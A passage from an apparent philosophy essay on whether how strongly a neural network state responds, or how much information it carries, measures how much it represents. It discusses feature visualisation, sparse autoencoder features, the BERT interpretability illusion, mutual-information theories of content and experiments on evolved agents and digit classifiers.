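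Sims's example near the weak end of the continuum is yeast. When glucose starts to run low, some wild strains begin resource-intensive preparations to digest another sugar, galactose, before the glucose is gone. Sims thinks the yeast's internal state describes the situation (there will soon be no glucose) and directs a response (start preparing now). The state can also be mistaken, as when a small dip in glucose sets off the preparations in an environment where glucose is plentiful. At this end, action always follows from the content, and the content depends partly on current stimuli. Beliefs, such as the belief that black widow spiders are poisonous, are at the strong end. Someone can hold that belief while living far from any black widow, and it may never lead to action.

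Engagement would tend to decrease toward the strong end of this continuum, because states at the weak end depend heavily on present stimuli and those at the strong end may not depend on them at all. A high engagement score might then indicate a simple kind of intentionality rather than a large amount of it.

It would not be a reliable indicator even of that, because the properties that Sims places along one line don't always occur together. The thought that there is a black widow on my sleeve involves concepts, so it belongs towards the strong end, but it may depend entirely on what I can see now. Sims's continuum also has a lower limit. To be on it, an organism must be able to spend resources now for the sake of its stability later, and he regards organisms that can't do this as merely reacting to their environment. A scale that includes many kinds of representation may therefore still need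 a yes-or-no test for whether something belongs on it.

### Applying a concept as taking a measurement

A different proposal is that content itself is graded. Pollon (2007), in *The Measure Of Meaning*, builds on work by the philosopher Chris Eliasmith and argues that applying a concept to an object is like measuring it. Measurements are seldom exactly right. We may find no difference in length between either of two rods and a third, then put the two side by side and find that one is longer. Pollon thinks concepts likewise fit objects more or less accurately, instead of either applying or not.

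Suppose someone looks at a black dog for three minutes and then answers questions about its colour. She correctly says it was black, and dark rather than light black, but when asked to choose between colour samples she eventually picks the wrong one. If any error makes her state a misrepresentation, hardly anyone ever represents anything correctly. Pollon prefers to say her representation was accurate at one level of precision and inaccurate at a finer one. He also argues that any cutoff for "correct" would be arbitrary, since an accuracy of 0.5 is hardly different from one of 0.4999.

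The accuracy of a set of measurements is how close their average is to the true value, and their precision is how little they vary. A scale that gives 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 kilograms for a 10-kilogram bag is precise but inaccurate. One that gives 8, 10 and 12 has the right average but is imprecise. Like the first scale, a state could respond in the same way every time but always be wrong.

Pollon uses the idea to explain how a cat can activate someone's dog state by mistake. The state's content is whatever it statistically depends on most across all stimulus conditions, which here is dogs. At dusk, however, a particular cat may have a higher statistical dependence with the dog state than with the cat state. The content is still *dog*, so the state misrepresents the cat. On this account, engagement by the present input shows what is activating the state now, but the state's content depends on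 a much wider range of conditions, including ones the system may never meet.

This explanation of error doesn't require graded content, though. Pollon argues that because statistical dependence comes in degrees and determines content, content must come in degrees too. But a state represents whatever it depends on most, however strong that dependence is. Suppose my dog state has a dependence of 0.8 on dogs and yours has one of 0.6, and that neither state depends as much on anything else. Both states represent dogs, and mine does so no more than yours, just as a mayor elected with 60% of the vote is no more the mayor than one elected with 51%.

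The comparison with measurement works best for quantities such as brightness or length, where an error has a size. It is much less clear how far a cat is from being a dog. Pollon suggests that complex representations are built from simpler ones that record physical amounts. Those amounts might provide a scale, but we would still need a rule for combining them into a single distance between cats and dogs.

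### Accuracy, confidence and degree of representing

Graded theories face a more general difficulty. A state's accuracy, the system's confidence and the degree to which the state represents anything are different matters, and a measure of one may give no information about the others.

Suppose a robot estimates its distance from a wall that is 12 metres away. It might estimate 12 metres but give only a 50% probability that the figure is within a metre of the truth, in which case its estimate is accurate but its confidence is low. Or it might be 99% confident in an estimate of 20 metres. That estimate is badly wrong, but it represents the distance no less than the accurate one does, because it must represent the distance in order to be wrong about it. If the number 12 happened to be in a part of the robot's memory that is never read, it would match the distance perfectly, but it would not represent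 the distance on any theory that requires a representation to be used.

Suppose a dog state is active at half its maximum. This could mean the animal doesn't look much like a typical dog, or that the system gives a probability of one half that it is a dog. A researcher might distinguish these by dimming the light while keeping the same animal in view, since that should lower the system's confidence without making the animal any less like a dog. But neither result would show that the state only half represents dogs.

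## Strength of activation and the search for a maximum

The strength version of the measure divides a state's activation on one input by the highest activation that state can reach. Researchers rarely state this fraction, but a common method for finding out what a unit represents relies on the same scale. They look for the inputs that activate the unit most and take its content to be whatever those inputs have in common. If this method works, the inputs with the highest activation reveal the unit's content, and lower activations show how close other inputs come to it.

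### Two ways to find the strongest inputs

The simpler method is to search a dataset. A researcher runs the network on a large collection of photographs, records the unit's activation on each one, and looks at the ten or twenty with the highest values. If nearly all of them show dogs, the researcher calls it a dog unit.

The other method, feature visualisation, creates an image from scratch. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, explains how this works for GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception-V1. A program starts from random noise and calculates, for each pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would raise the unit's activation. It changes each pixel slightly in that direction, then repeats the process on the new image. After many rounds, the noise has turned into a picture that activates the unit strongly.

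A picture made this way can separate what causes the activation from what merely accompanies the cause. If most dogs in a dataset wear collars, the strongest photographs won't show whether the unit responds to the dog or the collar, but the program should draw a collar only if it raises the activation. However, the program usually produces a single extreme example, whereas a dataset also contains inputs that activate the unit moderately or barely. For one of GoogLeNet's units, the program drew the top of a dog's head with both eyes. When Olah and his co-authors had it make several pictures that differed from one another, some had no eyes, but all had the texture of fur. The photographs broadly supported this finding, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with roughly the texture and colour of dog fur.

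An unrestricted search for the picture that most activates a unit finds fine, noisy patterns that don't look like anything recognisable. Researchers therefore restrict the search, for instance by penalising fine-grained noise, by requiring the picture to keep its effect when shifted or rotated a little, or by allowing only pictures that resemble real photographs. Stricter rules give more recognisable pictures, but they make it harder to tell whether something in the picture, such as a dog, came from the unit or from the rules. They also leave fewer pictures to choose from, which can lower the maximum activation but never raise it. If the maximum falls, the strength of any given photograph relative to it rises.

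Some units have no single content to find. Another GoogLeNet unit, for example, responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) uses a small example to explain why training can favour such mixtures. Four kinds of input, A, B, C and D, are equally common, and each has its own correct next token. A model with one on-off neuron has to predict the token, and its loss is a penalty that grows as it gives the correct token a lower probability. If the neuron is on only for A, the model can give the correct token a probability of 1 a quarter of the time, but otherwise has to split the probability among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for A and B, the model always has to split the probability between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that responds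 to both A and B. Even when that neuron is fully on, we can't tell from it whether the input was A or B.

### One neuron and four collections of text

Another weakness of searching a dataset is that the answer can depend on the dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran the language model BERT on 624,712 sentences from four collections and recorded the activations in its final layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In a Wikipedia-based question-answering set, they began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in 1940. In novels, they described someone taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a pocket or briefcase. Researchers who each searched only one of these collections would have given the neuron clear but different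 labels.

The team then checked whether neuron 221 was unusual. Pairs of annotators read sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the sentences that activated some neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, against 14% of the random sets. Across the four collections, the neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions in activation space yielded patterns about as often as neurons did, at 82%, so a pattern among the sentences that most strongly activate a direction is poor evidence that the model uses that direction.

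Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences have similar activations, so the ones furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a topic, whether or not the direction encodes that topic. Each collection also occupies its own region of the space, so the sentences furthest out differ from one collection to the next. The annotators may also have imagined some of the patterns. Two of the six found a pattern for little more than half of the directions they read, while another found 1.6 patterns per direction.

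In a different test, the researchers sorted sentences from the whole range of activations into five bands and counted how often particular words occurred in each. In the Quora questions, "quick" became steadily rarer as the activation of neuron 275 rose. Within a given collection, between 23% and 30% of neuron-word pairs showed a steady rise or fall like this, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Just under 2% did so in all four collections, which is still far more than chance would produce across all four. Some neurons therefore do track something consistently, but the evidence is a gradual trend that nobody would notice by reading the top ten sentences.

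### Pictures unlike any photograph

A synthetic image doesn't depend on a dataset, but the network may process it quite differently from a photograph. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks designed to make feature visualisation misleading. They added a small circuit to Inception-V1 that includes a detector for synthetic images. The circuit's final unit copies the activation of a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and of a doughnut unit when the input is synthetic. Feature visualisation therefore produces an image of a doughnut for a unit that doesn't respond to doughnuts in photographs. When the researchers did this to every unit in the last layer, the network's accuracy on a standard set of photographs fell from 69.1% to 68.7%.

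Their second method needed no detector. They gave each of the 512 units in one layer of another classifier, ResNet-50, an extra component that stays at zero unless the unit's activation rises above anything the photographs had produced. Feature visualisation then gave nearly the same picture for all 512 units, and the network's accuracy didn't change. The method works only because synthetic images usually activate units much more than photographs do.

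Most networks haven't been tampered with, so Geirhos and colleagues also tested an ordinary Inception-V1. In each layer, they compared the activations for a synthetic image for a class, such as cats, with the activations for photographs of that class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. In the first two-thirds of the layers, the synthetic images scored close to 0, so the activations for a synthetic cat resembled those for photographs of pizza about as much as those for photographs of cats. The similarity rose only in the last third.

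They also proved that a unit's maximum reveals little about the rest of its behaviour. Suppose we know that a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 10, and we know the exact images that produce those two extremes. If we guess 5 for every other image, we are never wrong by more than 5. No other method can guarantee a smaller error, because for any method there is a possible unit with the same two extremes for which the method's guess is wrong by at least 5 on some image. Nor can any method guarantee to tell whether an image's activation is closer to the top or the bottom of the range. Knowing that the activation changes only slowly between similar images can help with that second question, and trained networks may be more predictable than the worst case. But the theorem doesn't depend on the size or age of the network, so it applies to current models as much as to Inception-V1. The researchers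 recommend using feature visualisation to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

### Eight out of ten or eight out of forty

Under the strength version, the result depends heavily on whether the search for a maximum includes synthetic images. Suppose a unit has an activation of 8 on a photograph of a dog. If the highest activation on any photograph in the dataset is 10, the strength is 0.8. If feature visualisation then finds an image that gives 40, the strength falls to 0.2, although neither the photograph nor the network has changed.

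The reason to use 10 is that the network will have to deal with photographs, but 10 is only the highest value in one collection. A larger collection might include a photograph that gives 16, which would lower the dog's strength to 0.5. In a collection of cars the highest value might be 3, and the dog would then have a strength of about 2.7, even though the scale was supposed to end at 1. Using 40 doesn't depend on a collection, but it compares the dog with a picture that nobody would recognise and that the network will probably never receive outside a laboratory.

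Many units have no built-in limit on their activation. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a common kind that replaces a negative sum with zero and passes a positive sum on unchanged. The neuron with weights of 0.8 and −0.5 had an activation of 0.6 for incoming values of 1 and 0.4. Its activation would be 6 for values of 10 and 4, and 60 for values of 100 and 40. In an image classifier, the brightness of each pixel is limited, so some image must produce the highest activation. But there are far too many images to check, and a program that improves an image step by step can stop at one that produces a higher activation than similar images but not the highest possible.

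An older kind of unit uses the sigmoid function, which maps any sum to a value between 0 and 1. Its activation has an upper limit that no finite sum reaches, but the activation as a fraction of that limit is still hard to interpret. A sum of 4 gives about 0.98 and a sum of 2 gives about 0.88, so halving the sum lowers the activation by only about 10%.

The size of an activation is partly arbitrary as well. Say the next layer multiplies the dog unit's 8 by an outgoing weight of 0.5, so that the unit contributes 4. Now double the unit's incoming weights, along with any constant in its sum, and halve the outgoing weight. The activation becomes 16, and the contribution is 16 × 0.25, which is still 4. In general, if z is the sum, w is the outgoing weight and c is any positive number,

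ReLU(cz) × (w/c) = ReLU(z) × w.

The network's output for each image stays exactly the same, although one activation has doubled. Units with other activation functions don't always allow such an exact exchange. Where it is possible, a fixed rule such as "count the unit as active above 10" has no basis in what the network does.

Dividing by the maximum removes this problem, because the 10 becomes 20 and 16/20 is still 0.8. But the result still depends on where zero is. If the dog unit's sum never falls below 2 on any image, an engineer could add 10 to the sum and subtract the effect of the extra 10 in the next layer. The output would again be the same, but the dog photograph would now give 18 out of a maximum of 20, for a strength of 0.9. Similarly, a day at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as one at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50.

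Someone who builds a system can choose the unit of activation. Kröger (2026), in *From syllable representation via gesture generation to articulation*, describes a speech model in which populations of simulated spiking neurons control the tongue, the lips and other parts of the vocal tract. He uses 1 as the reference value for activation throughout, so a command of 0.70 to open the velum, which lets air into the nose, is 70% of the reference. But the signal that starts the next syllable has an amplitude of 1.5, and Kröger notes that 1 is not a universal ceiling. If he had given that signal the value 1 and adjusted the rest of the model to match, the velum command would have been about 0.47 and the mouth would have moved in the same way.

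The unit of activation is a convention, but the amplitudes still affect the results. After Kröger raised the velum command to 0.90 and changed the commands for opening the glottis, the number of successful runs rose from 57 to 60 out of 60. His model also has one real maximum, which comes from how the next stage uses the activations. When that stage combines them to position the articulators, it treats any activation above 1 as 1, so 1.2 has no more effect than 1. Most units in a trained network have no documented cut-off of this kind.

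### Strong and weak activations of a feature

Sparse autoencoders should make strength easier to interpret, because they aim to give each feature a single content. Bricken and colleagues introduce theirs with a language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The autoencoder rewrites the list of activations h(s) for an input s as a sum of directions:

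h(s) ≈ b + f₁(s)d₁ + f₂(s)d₂ + … + fₙ(s)dₙ.

Each d is the direction of one feature, f(s) is that feature's activation on the input, and b is a constant list of numbers. The autoencoder computes each f with a weighted sum and a ReLU, so a feature's activation can be zero or any positive number. Training penalizes both inaccurate reconstructions and large feature activations, which keeps most features at zero. The language model had one layer with 512 neurons, and the researchers used 8 billion samples of its activity to obtain sets of between 512 and 131,072 features.

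An autoencoder could reduce the penalty by making a feature's activation ten times smaller and its direction ten times longer, which leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, prevent this by multiplying each activation by the length of its direction and treating the product as the feature's activation. An activation of 2 on a direction of length 3 then counts as 6, and so does 0.2 on a direction of length 30. This sensible convention makes activations within one autoencoder comparable, but it doesn't supply a maximum. In the autoencoder with 34 million features that they trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, roughly 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, so measuring their strength as a fraction of the highest observed activation would mean dividing zero by zero.

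Researchers interpret features as they do neurons, from the texts that activate them most. The best-known feature was most active on text about the Golden Gate Bridge. To check labels like this one, Templeton and colleagues had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 activating examples for each of four features on how well they fitted the feature's label. The examples with strong activations all fitted their labels closely. The bridge feature also activated more weakly on text about similar bridges, other monuments and nearby attractions. The researchers chose these four features for their simple interpretations, so the ratings don't show how well labels fit in general.

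A text about another bridge might activate the feature at 20% of its maximum. That strength is consistent with the model faintly representing the Golden Gate Bridge. It is also consistent with the feature representing something broader, such as famous landmarks, of which the Golden Gate Bridge happens to be the strongest example in this dataset.

The online post *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming features after their strongest examples. It argues that the Golden Gate Bridge feature's name gives a false sense of security, because the bridge is irrelevant most of the time that the feature is active. As a hypothetical example, if 1,000 tokens activate the feature, 50 might concern the bridge and have an average activation of 8, while the other 950 have an average of 1. The label fits the 50 strongest activations, but if the next layer responds in proportion to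 activation, they contribute a total of 400, compared with 950 from the weaker ones.

A commenter on the post suggested hiding every activation below about half of the maximum, which would leave a clean record of when the model is strongly engaged with the bridge. Another commenter explained why the weak activations matter. A later feature might add the bridge feature to a feature for positive sentiment. If the bridge feature has an activation of 8 and the sentiment feature has an activation of 1, we understand the result well enough, because the bridge label fits at that level. If both have an activation of 1, half of the result comes from a weak bridge activation that nobody has interpreted, and the model would still use that activation if a cut-off hid it from us.

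The strength version would be most secure if the strong feature hypothesis were true. On this hypothesis, a network computes only by operating on features, each of which is a direction in activation space with one content that people can understand. A complete catalogue of features would then describe the network, and each activation would show how much of one content was present. Researchers have good evidence that networks represent many contents as directions, but this doesn't show that they represent everything that way.

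A network might use one direction to count the steps in an internal procedure, like a loop counter in a program. It would have an activation strength on every input, but its strongest inputs might have nothing visible in common, because the count concerns the procedure and not the text. Another direction might mark plural nouns when the model is choosing a verb, although its strongest examples all belong to some narrower class. Knowing that a feature is active on Arabic text doesn't tell us how the model recognises Arabic. The feature might detect only the letters or also depend on the grammar, and its activation on an ordinary Arabic sentence could be the same either way.

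Some contents may not correspond to any direction. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that systems can represent things tacitly, through complex dispositions that don't break down into separate inner rules or statements. For example, a chess program that chooses one move over another after searching a huge number of continuations must have some state that records the decision, but it may have none that represents the reason for it. The program would then represent the reason only through the search as a whole, and there would be no activation to divide by a maximum.

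### The cow at night

Even if we had a clear maximum and a feature with a single content, a high activation could still be a mistake. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between two researchers, uses the example of someone who sees a cow through a window at night and takes it for a horse. A network might have a state for horses with a maximum activation of 10 that reaches 9 on a horse in daylight, 9 on the cow at night, and 5 on a horse half hidden by a hedge. The strength version scores the mistaken cow as high as the horse in daylight and well above the half-hidden horse, which the network identified correctly.

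A researcher who labelled this state from its activations would find horses and dark cows among the strongest examples. They might conclude that it has mixed content, like the unit for cats, foxes and cars, when the network actually mistakes some cows for horses. Measuring strength only on horses would exclude the cows, but we would first have to decide that the state represents horses, which is what we were using the strongest examples to find out.

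Steve answers as functional theories do, that if training shaped the state to respond to horses, its response to the cow is a malfunction. John infers that researchers need to study what training selected for as well as what the finished network does. A commenter objected that past selection may not distinguish the two contents, because if no cow at night came up in training, nothing selected against responding to one. The commenter suggested looking at future selection. If a friend points out the animal's horns and the state then stops responding to cows at night, its earlier response was an error. This is hard to apply to a network whose weights nobody will adjust again, because it faces no future selection and so, on this account, could never make a mistake.

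Another commenter proposed looking at the predictions that follow from the activation. If the observer confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, and it reveals a cow, the observer was wrong. If the observer gives equal odds to a horse's coat and a cow's, "horse or cow at night" may describe the content accurately. This is a better test than the strength of the activation, and researchers could run it on a system that makes predictions. It would be less useful for a classifier that only outputs the word "horse". In either case, the evidence is what the system does after the state becomes active, and the system might make the same confident prediction at an activation of 5 as at 9.

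Some replies deny that the state is wrong, since it may represent things that look like a horse, and the cow at night does look like one. But it is hard to define "looks like a horse" without including everything that activates the state, which would bring back the disjunction problem. A more promising suggestion is that the state represents horses but also responds to anything close enough to one, such as any image that differs from a picture of a horse by less than a certain amount. Responding to the cow at night would then be an error of a definite size. The commenter who suggested this recognized that it works less well for Santa Claus, because there is no real Santa for an image to be close to.

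The measurement may also be at fault. An autoencoder feature labelled "cat" might respond to raccoons although the network's own way of detecting cats does not, or later layers might correct the error before it affects the output. The network may also have no separate state for horses. One unit could respond to horses and submarines, and another to horses and tarantula legs, and the network could still recognise horses reliably if the next layer responds only when both units are active. A photograph of a submarine might then activate the first unit to its maximum, for a strength of 1, without the network mistaking the submarine for a horse.

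## Information about actual inputs and the information a state could carry

The information version of the measure compares the bits a state carries about its actual inputs with the bits it could carry, and it doesn't need a maximum activation. Claude Shannon introduced the mathematics for both quantities in his 1948 theory of communication.

### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Let X be the input and p(x) the probability of a particular input x. The entropy of X is

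H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. In words, entropy is our average uncertainty about which input will arrive, measured in bits. Four equally likely inputs have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to find out which one occurred.

Let Y be the value of the state. The mutual information between input and state is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

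where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about the input that remains once we know the state's value. Mutual information is therefore the amount of uncertainty that learning the state's value removes.

The capacity of the state is

C = max I(X;Y), taken over all choices of p(x).

We keep the state's responses to each input fixed, vary how often the inputs occur, and take the highest mutual information that results.

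Capacity depends on how reliable a state is as well as on how many values it has. An on-off state that never makes a mistake has a capacity of 1 bit. If it takes the wrong value 10% of the time, its capacity falls to about 0.53 bits. When the two kinds of input are equally common, the unreliable state carries the full 0.53 bits, so it scores 1 relative to its own capacity but 0.53 relative to that of an error-free state. Anyone using the ratio has to decide whether "could carry" refers to the state as it is or to an error-free version of it.

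### Four inputs on two roads

A network receives images of a road from a camera, and one of its states always takes one value for an empty road, another for a car, a third for a cyclist and a fourth for a pedestrian. On a busy street where all four are equally common, the state carries 2 bits per image. This equals its capacity, so the ratio of information carried to capacity is 1.

Now someone moves the camera to a quiet lane, where the road is empty 97% of the time and each of the other inputs occurs 1% of the time. The state now carries

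−0.97 log₂ 0.97 − 3 × 0.01 log₂ 0.01 ≈ 0.24 bits.

The ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.12 because there is less traffic. The wiring is the same, and a cyclist still produces exactly the same value as on the busy street. If the state represented cyclists there, it is hard to see why it should represent them any less here.

As with the earlier dog state, rarer values are more informative. The value for a cyclist provides about 6.6 bits on the lane and 2 bits on the busy street. On the lane, over 80% of the information comes from the 3% of images that show something on the road.

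A less discriminating state can get a higher ratio. A state that distinguishes only an empty road from an occupied one has a capacity of 1 bit and carries about 0.19 bits on the lane, for a ratio of 0.19. The state that can tell a cyclist from a car scores 0.12. Comparing bits instead of ratios ranks the two states correctly, but the coarse state still carries 80% as much information as the fine one, because there is so rarely anything on this lane to tell apart.

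Neuroscientists sometimes use a different denominator. Heemskerk (2024), in *How Informational Teleosemantics Works*, cites work by Borst and Theunissen (1999) that takes a neuron's own entropy as the most information it could carry, and compares this with the part of the entropy that is noise. The road state has no noise, so it would score 1 on both roads. This score is a useful measure of reliability, but it doesn't measure how much the state distinguishes. A state whose only inputs were cars and empty roads would also score 1 if it always distinguished the two.

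### Actual and possible variation

Philosophers of biology have had a similar dispute about causes. Geneticists explain an organism's traits by its genes and treat the rest of the cell as background, although it is just as necessary. John Stuart Mill had asked what, apart from our interests, could justify singling out one cause like this. Waters (2007), in *Causes that Make a Difference*, argues that something in the world can, using the notion of an actual difference maker. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* explains that such a cause and its effect must both actually vary in a specified population, and that the variation in the cause must account for at least part of the variation in the effect. If laboratory flies differ in eye colour because they differ in one gene, and all have the same working cell machinery, the gene is an actual difference maker and the machinery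 is not.

Another way to single out genes is by their specificity, which is roughly how finely a cause controls its effect. A dimmer controls a lamp more finely than a switch does. In *Measuring Causal Specificity*, Griffiths and colleagues (2015) propose measuring specificity with information theory, and they show that it is well defined only relative to a probability distribution over the states of the cause. If people use a dimmer's sixteen settings equally often, the dimmer gives 4 bits of information about the brightness of a lamp that is on. But if a household never touches the dimmer and has the switch on half the time, the dimmer gives no information and the switch gives 1 bit.

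Both obvious choices of distribution over a cause's values have awkward results. If we give every possible value equal weight, specificity alone doesn't set DNA apart. *Causal Specificity Biological Possibility and Non parity* points out that someone could in principle get very fine control over which proteins are made by manipulating certain enzymes that help to build them. Probably no laboratory could carry out such contrived manipulations, but they are physically possible. If we count only actual variation, DNA accounts for almost none of the difference between a liver cell and a nerve cell, because nearly all the cells in one developing body have the same DNA. A compromise is to count only the values that are biologically normal for the organism.

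The same three choices apply to the road state. Actual variation on the lane gives 0.24 bits, and all possible variation gives 2 bits. A compromise would use the mix of traffic on the roads engineers built the network for, if we can identify those roads. The engagement measure divides one of actual and possible variation by the other, so it needs both distributions. How to choose the possible cases is a problem for every version of the measure.

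*Causal selection in context* (2025) reports that philosophers still cite features such as specificity, stability and proportionality to explain why scientists emphasise some causes over others. But "specificity" covers two ideas. In *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, Bourrat argues that most attempts to measure specificity with information theory have captured only one of them. He proposes a measure for the other, in which each value of the cause goes with one value of the effect. For example, a state with a different value for each of four equally common animals carries 2 bits and identifies exactly which animal is present. A state with four values for eight equally common animals, two animals to each value, also carries 2 bits but always leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about which animal is present.

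### What a state adds to the sensors

The light sensor in the road camera carries at least as much information about the current image as any state that the network computes from that image alone. If carrying information were the whole story, we would have to say that the sensor represents the road at least as well as the network does. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, reject this. A digital camera's chip maps the scene onto a stored pattern, they argue, but the camera has not learned anything that will affect its future states. They therefore count only the information that internal states add to the sensors:

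R = H(E:M|S) = H(E|S) − H(E|S,M).

Here E is the state of the environment, S is the state of the sensors and M is the state of everything else inside the system. R is how much knowing M reduces uncertainty about E when S is already known. If the road state depends only on the current image, its R is zero on both the street and the lane. A state that stayed active after a cyclist had disappeared behind a parked van would have a positive R. Activity decoupled from present input can therefore raise R, although it lowers a simple engagement score.

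Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that catch falling blocks. An agent moves along the bottom row of a grid 20 squares wide and 20 high while a block falls diagonally towards it. The agent should catch blocks two squares wide and avoid blocks four squares wide. It has four upward-looking sensors with a gap in the middle. Most sensor readings fit a block of either size, so the agent has to compare readings from at least two moments to succeed.

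Each agent was controlled by either an artificial neural network or a "Markov brain", which is a network of logic gates. Both kinds of network had four sensor nodes, two motor nodes and ten internal nodes. The researchers started from random networks, tested each one on all 80 combinations of starting position, block size and direction, and let the better ones leave more copies, with random mutations. They repeated this for 10,000 generations in each of 200 runs per kind of network. They then computed R for four yes-or-no facts: whether any sensor was active, whether the block was to the left or the right, whether it was small or large, and which way it was moving.

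On average, R and performance rose over the generations for both kinds of network, and the Markov brains ended up higher on both measures. The Markov brains solved the task perfectly in 18 of the 200 runs, while the best neural networks got 77 of the 80 cases right. The Markov brains' movements also became harder to predict from the sensor readings just before them, which suggests that internal states increasingly guided the agent. Internal states carried more information about the environment two steps earlier than about the present environment, so the networks had developed a short memory.

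This looks like evidence that R tracks something useful, but it comes mostly from the Markov brains. Among the 200 Markov brains at the end of the runs, those with a higher R tended to perform better, with a rank correlation of 0.55. Among the neural networks the correlation was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two quantities can rise together over 10,000 generations without one explaining the other. The researchers suggest that it is harder for neural networks to store facts about the environment. The way they calculated R may also have mattered, because they reduced each internal unit of the neural networks to two values, negative or not. They argue that rounding introduces no bias, but the argument is exact only for very fine divisions.

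R measures actual variation. The researchers estimated its probabilities from recorded frequencies, so a combination of states that never occurred was given a probability of zero even if it was possible. They chose an equal mix of small and large blocks. If only one block in a hundred had been large, R for block size could not have exceeded about 0.08 bits in any network, however well the network stored this information.

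R can also be positive for information about something a state doesn't track. For example, an agent's internal state might record whether its head is turned left or right, while its sensor shows only whether a block is on the side it is facing. Neither the head's direction nor the sensor reading alone carries information about where the block is, but together they determine it. R for the block's position is therefore 1 bit, although the internal state is about the head.

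### The item a state carries most information about

Heemskerk's proposal, which he calls maxMI, uses these quantities to determine what a state represents, which none of them specifies alone. On this view, a state represents whichever item in the environment it shares the most mutual information with, out of a limited set of candidates. Heemskerk argues that some neuroscientists already follow this rule when they work out what a cell represents, although nobody has stated it as a theory.

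He adds three restrictions. The calculation should count only differences in the state that later parts of the system can use, and only differences in the environment that the senses can detect. The candidates must also fit the role that the relevant part of the system plays in some capacity, such as recognising faces. This role depends on what the part contributes now, not on its evolutionary history.

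Heemskerk illustrates the idea with a neuron that helps people recognise faces and might represent the distance between the eyes, the distance between the ears or the width of the mouth. As a simpler numerical example, suppose a neuron always fires at a face with wide-set eyes and a wide mouth, 70% of the time if only the eyes are wide-set, 30% of the time if only the mouth is wide, and never if neither is. If half of all faces have wide-set eyes and half, independently, have wide mouths, the neuron carries 0.39 bits about the eyes and 0.07 bits about the mouth. According to maxMI, it therefore represents the distance between the eyes.

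The evidence that neuroscientists follow this rule comes from their methods. To find a neuron's spike-triggered average, researchers show it many stimuli and average those that make it fire. If the stimuli follow a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution and some further mild conditions hold, this average picks out the feature with which the neuron shares the most mutual information. For other stimuli the average can be misleading, and researchers treat this as an error to correct. In 2004, Sharpee and colleagues introduced an alternative that searches directly for the features that maximise mutual information. Both methods use every stimulus that made the neuron fire, which is an advantage over looking only at its ten strongest stimuli. They show that neuroscientists look for what best predicts a neuron's firing, but saying that the neuron represents this is a further step.

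The philosopher Nicholas Shea doesn't take that step. He thinks a theory of content needs only a correlation, meaning that the state's being active changes the probability of the thing it represents. That thing is the content because the correlation explains why evolution or learning preserved the behaviour. An animal's alarm state might carry more information about a dark moving shape than about hawks, but the animal's ancestors survived because they avoided hawks. Heemskerk replies that Shea wants to explain why the animal has the state at all, whereas maxMI is meant to explain how the animal detects anything. This seems right, but it means that the two theories may assign different contents to the same state, so anyone asking what the state represents has to say which explanation they want.

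A change in the population can also change the content. Suppose the person with the simplified face neuron moves to a place where 97% of people have wide-set eyes and half still have wide mouths. The neuron responds to each face exactly as before, but it now carries only 0.05 bits about the eyes, because they hardly vary, and 0.13 bits about the mouth. According to maxMI, it has stopped representing the distance between the eyes and now represents the width of the mouth. Heemskerk could accept this, since he says that a state's content at any time is the item with which it then shares the most mutual information. But it would be strange to say that moving had changed what the neuron represents before the person had learned anything. We could avoid this result by fixing one distribution permanently, but then the content would depend on inputs other than those the person now receives.

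### Reading content from connections

One way to avoid the problem of how often inputs occur is to ignore current inputs altogether. Lässig (2025), in *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, tries to identify what a neuron represents from a network's connections. His interest in this comes from consciousness. A string of bits can encode a picture or a song, depending on the program that reads it, but he thinks that a brain state that is an experience of a red square could not equally well be an experience of a green triangle. He defines the ambiguity of a representation R (not to be confused with the measure of the same name) as

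Ambiguity = H(I|R),

where I stands for the possible interpretations. This is the uncertainty about what R represents that remains once we know R itself.

Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each had 784 input neurons (one per pixel), two hidden layers of 50 neurons, and ten output neurons (one per digit). He trained 1,000 networks normally and 1,000 with dropout, which randomly switches off some hidden neurons (here 20%) at each step, and left another 1,000 untrained. He then shuffled the output neurons and asked whether one could tell which digit each stood for.

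In the method he calls geometric matching, he calculated how similar the incoming weights were for every pair of output neurons, which gave a ten-by-ten table for each network. He averaged the tables of five networks in which he knew which neuron stood for which digit. For a shuffled network, he tried all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten neurons and chose the one that brought its table closest to the average. This identified the digit correctly every time in networks trained with dropout and 38% of the time in networks given ordinary training, where chance is 10%. Both kinds of network were almost equally good at recognising digits, so we can't infer from a network's performance how easily someone can read its contents from its weights.

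The perfect result is less certain than it sounds, because Lässig tested geometric matching on only ten networks of each kind. He used the 1,000 networks for a second method, training a decoder on the tables of 800 and testing it on the other 200. The decoder was right about 75% of the time with dropout and 25% without.

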